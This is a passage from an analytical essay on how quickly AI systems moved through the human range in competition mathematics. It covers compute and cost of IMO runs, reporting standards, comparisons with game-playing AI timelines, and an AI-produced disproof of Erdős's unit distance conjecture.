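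More attempts still help, but for proofs, more varied attempts helped much more. On 30 olympiad problems, doubling one Nemotron model's attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score from 135 to 139 out of 210. That gain of 1.9 percentage points is about what o1 gained per doubling with re-ranking on the AIME. But when the researchers spent the same number of tokens on 64 attempts by a differently trained version, the score rose to 159.

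### The cost of an IMO score

AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems in 2024, while the gold-medal systems of 2025 finished within the students' time limit. The 2025 systems did not necessarily use much less compute, because a time limit doesn't restrict the number of chips running at once.

Sequoia Capital interviewed the three researchers behind OpenAI's 2025 IMO result in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The interviewer says reasoning time grew a thousandfold in about a year, from a tenth of a minute to around 100 minutes. The researchers say they also scaled up parallel computing, without saying by how much, and that they used a lot of compute on problem 6, for which the model eventually gave no answer. According to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*, the IMO's organisers couldn't confirm how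 much computing power either company's system had used.

Nvidia published a full account of the compute used in its 2026 gold-level run, which took 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,785 GPU-hours. Spread over two 4.5-hour sessions, that is more than 500 GPUs running at once.

Token use varied greatly between problems. The system's proof of problem 1 was ready after 5.6 million tokens, while the proof it submitted for problem 6 took 312 million and earned one point. All six submitted proofs were ready within 100 minutes, and the system did not improve them in the rest of the session. After the deadline, it used another 610 million tokens to find a better proof of problem 6, nearly doubling the total for that problem.

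About 55 billion of Nemotron's parameters are active for each token. At two operations per active parameter, 2.31 billion tokens take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, excluding the extra compute for long contexts. That is about a ten-thousandth of Minerva's training compute. If we added inference compute to training compute, even a run this large would be too small to show in the total, so the two need separate columns.

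Claude Opus 5 got a perfect score using far fewer tokens than Nemotron. Anthropic limited each solution to 256,000 tokens, so the six proofs that human experts graded took at most about 1.5 million, not counting a possible rerun. Nemotron used about 1,500 times as many. The comparison in FLOP could be quite different, because it also depends on each model's size, and Anthropic hasn't published the size of Opus 5.

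The lowest prices come from Cline's test on the 2026 problems:

| Model | Score | Price |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 graded the proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions.

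Each score combines a model's best attempts at the six problems, but each price covers only one run. Five runs of DeepSeek V4 Flash at 12 cents each would still cost only about 60 cents, so the more serious problem is how the best attempts were selected. Graders who had the solutions picked them, which is re-ranking with a judge that contestants don't have.

DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron both scored 30. Even if a GPU-hour cost a dollar, Nemotron's run would have cost about $4,800, nearly 40,000 times as much as DeepSeek's. Efficiency may explain some of this difference, but the conditions also differed, because official graders marked Nemotron's proofs and its system had to choose its own submissions. The announcements of 2024 and 2025 included no prices, so it is unclear how far the cost of an IMO medal has fallen.

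### One model at two human levels

Two people could test o1 on the same AIME papers and honestly disagree about whether it reached the top 1% of qualifiers, because the result depends on how much compute it spends on answering. Compute can make a larger difference in other contests. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allow, it scored 213 points, at the 49th percentile of contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold cutoff.

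Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of a medal on the 2025 IMO problems in MathArena's best-of-32 test. Huang and Yang reached gold level with the same model by having it repeatedly check and revise its proofs (*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*). They got the same result with Grok 4 and GPT-5, although GPT-5 came out after the contest. Both Gemini results fairly describe what the model could do, one with a simple selection method and the other inside a carefully designed system.

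Two versions of Google's Deep Think scored two medal levels apart. The one entered in the 2025 IMO scored 35 points, a gold. The public release scored 61%, or about 26 points, a bronze, according to a Google internal evaluation cited by Epoch AI. Google calls the public model a "variation" of the other, so the two may differ in training as well as compute. Even so, a reader who knew only that Deep Think won gold would overestimate the public version.

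### A reporting rule

Every crossing should come with five facts:

- **Samples:** how many attempts the model made, and who or what chose the one that counted.
- **Tokens:** the total, including discarded attempts and any checking by other models.
- **Time:** how long the run took and on how many chips. *AutoFyn Technical Report* notes that some of its runs continue until a fixed budget expires, so their length is not the time the model needed to find its final answer.
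- **Tools:** code, search, formal checkers and the harness. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, a workflow of repeated solving and review raised GPT-5.6's result on a set of 304 formal proof tasks from 112 to 251.
- **Cost:** the price of everything above, including failed runs.

Few published results meet this standard.

| Result | Samples and selection | Tokens | Time | Tools | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
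| o1, 13.9 on the 2024 AIME | 1,000 per problem; a scoring model chose | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI's model, 35 at the 2025 IMO | Parallel computing, amount not given | Not given | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None | Not given |
| Nemotron, 30 at the 2026 IMO | 384 per problem in the first round; models chose | 2.31 billion | Two 4.5-hour sessions | None | 4,785 GPU-hours |
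| Claude Opus 5, 42 on the 2026 IMO | Four per problem; experts graded the first | At most 256,000 per solution | Not given | None | Not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 30 on the 2026 IMO | Several runs; graders' best score on each problem | Not given | Not given | Submission tool only | $0.12 for the best run |

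## Judging what the gaps say about speed through the human range

Language models went from the PhD student's score on MATH to a perfect IMO score in 40 months. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of people who have just learned the game to that of the best player in the world. Competition mathematics is probably an unusually fast case, but the 40 months cover a different range of people, starting with a computer science PhD student and ending with school students.

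### How long other tasks took

The research group AI Impacts has dated AI's progress from low to high human skill in five other tasks. The dates below for chess and draughts come from its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and those for the computer game StarCraft come from Korzekwa (2020).

| Task | Low endpoint | High endpoint | Time |
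|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program plays at a beginner's rating of about 800, 1957 | A program's rating exceeds the best human's, 2006 | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Arthur Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook draws six games with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years, at least 33 |
| Go | Programs beat beginners, by 1987 | AlphaGo beats the top-ranked player, 2017 | More than 30 years |
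| StarCraft | Bots beat new players, 1998 | AlphaStar beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Image classification | AlexNet beats untrained people, 2012 | ResNet beats a trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

The evidence for the low endpoints is thin. For draughts, AI Impacts infers beginner-level play in 1956 partly from reports that IBM's share price rose after the company showed Samuel's program to shareholders. For StarCraft, Korzekwa relies on private conversations with bot developers. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project on the same question as AI Impacts', found that people had tested programs for some tasks only against experts, so those tasks have no low endpoint. An error of three years matters little in a gap of 30 years, but it is twice the 18 months that models took on MATH.

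The high endpoints also differ. The chess figure would be 40 years instead of 49 if the endpoint were Deep Blue's match win over Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaStar's opponent had finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the StarCraft figure does not extend to the best player. An IMO gold medal is even further from a world title, since 72 students won gold in 2025.

Image classification is the closest match to MATH. Both tests have a fixed dataset, automatic marking and human scores from a handful of people. AI Impacts got its low endpoint by asking five people to try the task with no time limit. They scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. AlexNet scored 84.7%, above the median but below the best of the five, and the winner of the 2010 contest scored 71.8%, just below the worst. The high endpoint is the score of the better of two people who had practised. Both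 time estimates are rough because they depend on a few volunteers' scores, so three years for images is not very different from about two for MATH.

Calendar time also depends on how fast developers add computing power and improve their methods. AI Impacts does not adjust its figures for this, so the short gaps in mathematics may partly reflect heavy investment since 2021 rather than a narrow human range.

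### Moving the endpoints

The choice of endpoints matters just as much within mathematics. The rows of the next table all use the same record of model scores and differ only in their markers and conditions.

| From | To | Conditions | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with 15/20 on MATH | Medallist with 18/20 | One attempt | May to September 2024 | 4 months |
| AIME median | IMO gold | General language models | September 2024 to July 2025 | 10 months |
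| Student with 8/20 | Medallist with 18/20 | One attempt | March 2023 to September 2024 | 18 months |
| AIME median | IMO gold | Public models, new problems | September 2024 to July 2026 | 22 months |
| Student with 8/20 | Medallist with 18/20 | Many attempts | June 2022 to May 2024 | 23 months |
| Student with 8/20 | Perfect IMO score | One attempt on MATH | March 2023 to July 2026 | 40 months |
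| Student with 8/20 | Perfect IMO score | Many attempts on MATH | June 2022 to July 2026 | 49 months |

The longest gap is twelve times the shortest, but three of the rows are consistent with each other. Models passed the medallist's MATH score and the AIME median in the same month, September 2024, so the 40 months consist of 18 months from the PhD student's score to the medallist's, 10 more to IMO gold and 12 more to a perfect score. Someone who reports "under a year" may therefore be describing part of the same period that someone else reports as "over three years".

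The pieces show no clear slowdown near the top of the human range, where Redwood Research expects progress to be slower than its estimate of one standard deviation per order of magnitude implies. But the dates are too coarse to rule out a slowdown. If a system became able to score 42 in the autumn of 2025, long before the next contest, the whole passage took about 30 months and the last piece took only two or three months.

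Even 49 months is only a fifth of the StarCraft figure. No choice among these markers makes mathematics look like Go or chess.

### The case for a fast and informative crossing

Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, measured progress by how long the best people need to solve one problem. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, he estimated about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 1 minute for MATH, 10 minutes for the AIME and 100 minutes for the IMO. Noam Brown added, in the statement that Willison reproduced, that AI companies were still using GSM8K to evaluate new models in 2024. On that account, AI progressed from GSM8K to the IMO, a thousandfold increase in human solving time, in at most 19 months.

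That overstates the speed, because companies can go on reporting a test long after their models have mastered it. GPT-4 passed the PhD student's score on MATH, the harder of the first two tests, in March 2023. Counting from then, the last two factors of ten took 28 months, which is still quick. Wei's scale also has the advantage of not depending on anyone's percentile.

Forecasts are another way to judge whether the speed was surprising. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Problem 6 counted as the hardest unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case problem 3 did. That exception applied in 2024, so AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 didn't count, and it failed on problem 3. No system solved problem 6 in 2025, so the deadline passed without an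 AI solving the hardest problem, but one did at the next contest.

Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. The forecast missed, as Google's and OpenAI's systems both solved problem 3. But the problem was only of medium difficulty, so the result counts for less than a 5% event normally would.

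### Who is missing from the range

All the human markers, even the lowest, come from selected groups. Popular Science points out that most people couldn't solve a single IMO problem. An ordinary adult would therefore score about zero, the same as someone who wrote nothing, so that score can't serve as a marker.

Leaving out ordinary adults makes the human range look narrower than it is and shortens the measured gaps, but there is a rough limit to how much time including them could add. In March 2021 the best model on MATH scored 6.9%. Any adult who would have scored higher was still ahead of the models then, so the time from models passing that adult to models reaching a perfect IMO score is at most 64 months, or a little over five years.

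This limit doesn't hold for everyone. Adults who have forgotten their school algebra might score below 6.9% on questions with no answer choices, and models could have passed them at some earlier, unknown date. Their low scores would also reflect how long ago they left school more than their ability. A few months of practice might move them a long way up the scale, which might not be true of beginners in a game like chess, who by definition haven't practised. Five years is probably the fairest figure to compare with AI Impacts' histories, and it is still far below 20.

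### Whether mathematics is unusually easy to train on

A stronger objection is that competition mathematics suits the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark each attempt, and Epoch AI notes that the training behind models' mathematical skill relies heavily on problems with short final answers. Rapid progress through the human range on such problems may be a poor guide to progress in law, management or laboratory work, which have no answer key.

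Wei replied that IMO proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Epoch AI grants this point, because the 2025 systems reliably wrote proofs that no program could mark, but disputes most of the rest. In other kinds of work, too, experts can recognise a good result but can't write a program to check for it.

The reply is only partly convincing. Mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid far more than managers agree on what makes a plan good, so proofs are much closer to automatic marking than most work is.

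A model that leads in mathematics can trail in software engineering, a neighbouring field in which programs can also mark much of the work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports scores on an index that combines many benchmarks, with separate versions for the two fields. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

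Another reason for doubt is that a system can earn its score differently from a person. Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO asks for a proof that any function with one property also has another. People solve it by establishing general facts about such functions. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly, in what Epoch AI describes as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis. The official guide for markers contains seven solutions, and none resembles AlphaProof's. A student who solves such a problem has probably found some structure in it, because there isn't time to work through every case, but the same score from a machine doesn't support that conclusion.

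This objection has weakened since 2024. The language models that won gold in 2025 mostly followed the steps a person would take, and the objection never applied to everything AlphaProof did.

### Whether IMO gold is near the top

IMO gold is near the top of the range for school students solving hard problems under a time limit, but the human range in mathematics as a whole extends well above it.

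Olympiad success predicts later achievement. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that medallists from the international science olympiads, about 1,000 students a year, win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes. They win these prizes at 20 times the rate of graduates from top universities, and IMO gold is an especially strong predictor. An earlier draft by Agarwal and Gaule put the medallists' share at 5%, or 13% for mathematics prizes, and estimated that about one in 50 IMO gold medallists wins a major science prize.

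The same figures show the limits of the medal as a predictor. By that estimate, 49 out of 50 gold medallists never win such a prize, and olympiad medallists have won only about an eighth of the mathematics prizes. The correlation also comes from people, in whom quick problem-solving tends to go with curiosity, patience and taste, but a model could solve problems quickly without having those other traits.

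Epoch AI tried to set a higher human baseline in 2025. It invited about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts to MIT and split them into eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that ranges from undergraduate to research level. The teams averaged 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 22%, or five problems, which beat the team average by less than one problem. At least one team solved each of those five.

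Epoch AI was unsure of the human score on FrontierMath. No team had experts in all four advanced subjects, so 19% is probably too low. Counting a problem as solved if any team solved it gives 35%, but that allows people eight attempts and the model only one. Adjusting for the easier mix of problems in the full benchmark raises the two figures to about 30% and 52%. Whether a model counts as ahead of humans at this level depends more on how human performance is defined than on the model's score.

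By January 2026, an IMO gold medal was no longer a useful upper marker for AI. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt treated a gold-level score on the most recent IMO as the baseline for what a leading model can do.

### From olympiad gold to the unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, ten months after the gold-medal results, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

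A row of *n* evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs that are one unit apart, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more by shrinking the grid. Take the number 65, which is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². In a grid of whole-number points, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, eight from each sum once the signs and the order vary. Dividing all lengths by √65 turns these into unit distances and gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, and for large *n* the method gives *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant.

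The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that this holds for any arrangement. OpenAI's model replaced the whole-number grid with points from more complicated number systems, which have more of these coincidences. It showed that for infinitely many *n*, some arrangements have at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

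Before this result, a commenter quoted in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* had argued that proving a major theorem takes "quite different capabilities" from winning an IMO. The two achievements came ten months apart, which suggests that the capabilities are less separate than the commenter thought. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. The disproof also came two months before any AI system got a perfect IMO score. This order is not very surprising, because contests and research don't form a single scale of difficulty, and few research mathematicians ever had a perfect score either.

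### What separates contest problems from research problems

IMO contestants know that each problem has a solution and that a strong student can find it in a few hours. In a July 2025 comment reproduced by Willison (2025), Litt compared the hour and a half that contestants have per problem with the months or years that good research takes. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, nearly 700 times as long as contestants have per problem. On Wei's scale, that gap is 2.8 orders of magnitude, almost as large as the gap between grade-school word problems and the IMO.

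The unit distance problem may not have needed nearly that much work, although it was open for 80 years. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians who studied the result, Melanie Matchett Wood says she believes the same experts would have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's, had anyone asked them to look for one, though nobody can test this. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for one, thought of using number systems of increasing complexity, and found the idea too daunting to pursue.

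Contest problems normally state what to prove, but here part of the difficulty was deciding whether to prove or disprove the conjecture. Erdős and most others who worked on it believed it was true. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, points out that a human discoverer would have had to doubt that belief, think the old construction worth generalising, and know a specialised branch of number theory. A problem's reputation can also hinder models. Two young enthusiasts told Quanta Magazine, for its article *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, that GPT-5.2 made little headway when they said a problem was unsolved, so they learned to make the problem sound easier.

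Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. There are about 1,000 possibilities for 10 bits and about a billion for 30. A system that tries many possibilities can therefore find proofs that need short hints, even surprising proofs, but it can't find those that need long hints by trial alone.

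Gowers guesses that the disproof needed fairly short hints, such as "look for a counterexample". The proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that settled a related Erdős problem probably needed much longer ones. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and was relieved to learn it was a disproof. Hint length is an informal measure, and Gowers didn't expect the distinction to protect mathematicians for long. In August, OpenAI announced ten more mathematical advances by another unreleased model, including solutions to three Erdős problems.

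Contests and research also differ in how people count failures. An IMO score covers all six problems, while a research announcement covers the problems the AI solved. Wood warns that the unit distance result does not reflect all the incorrect proofs AI has produced. OpenAI ran its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement gives no success rate. Google DeepMind reported that an agent it tested that spring solved 9 of 353 open problems, or 2.5%, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. That would be a very low score in a contest, but no person was known to have solved any of the nine.

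Choosing the problems after the fact can make almost anything look superhuman. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, written after AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, proposes that an agent is superintelligent if it can set questions that no human expert can answer, has the answers, and can easily show that they are right. A short program that multiplies two 300-digit primes and asks for the factors passes this test, so the test can't show why the Jacobian result is far more impressive.

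Litt says mathematicians in fields such as algebraic geometry often work on long programmes rather than single problems, and in May 2026 he thought AI had so far had minimal effect there. AI use was already spreading through mathematics as a whole. Epoch AI found that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.
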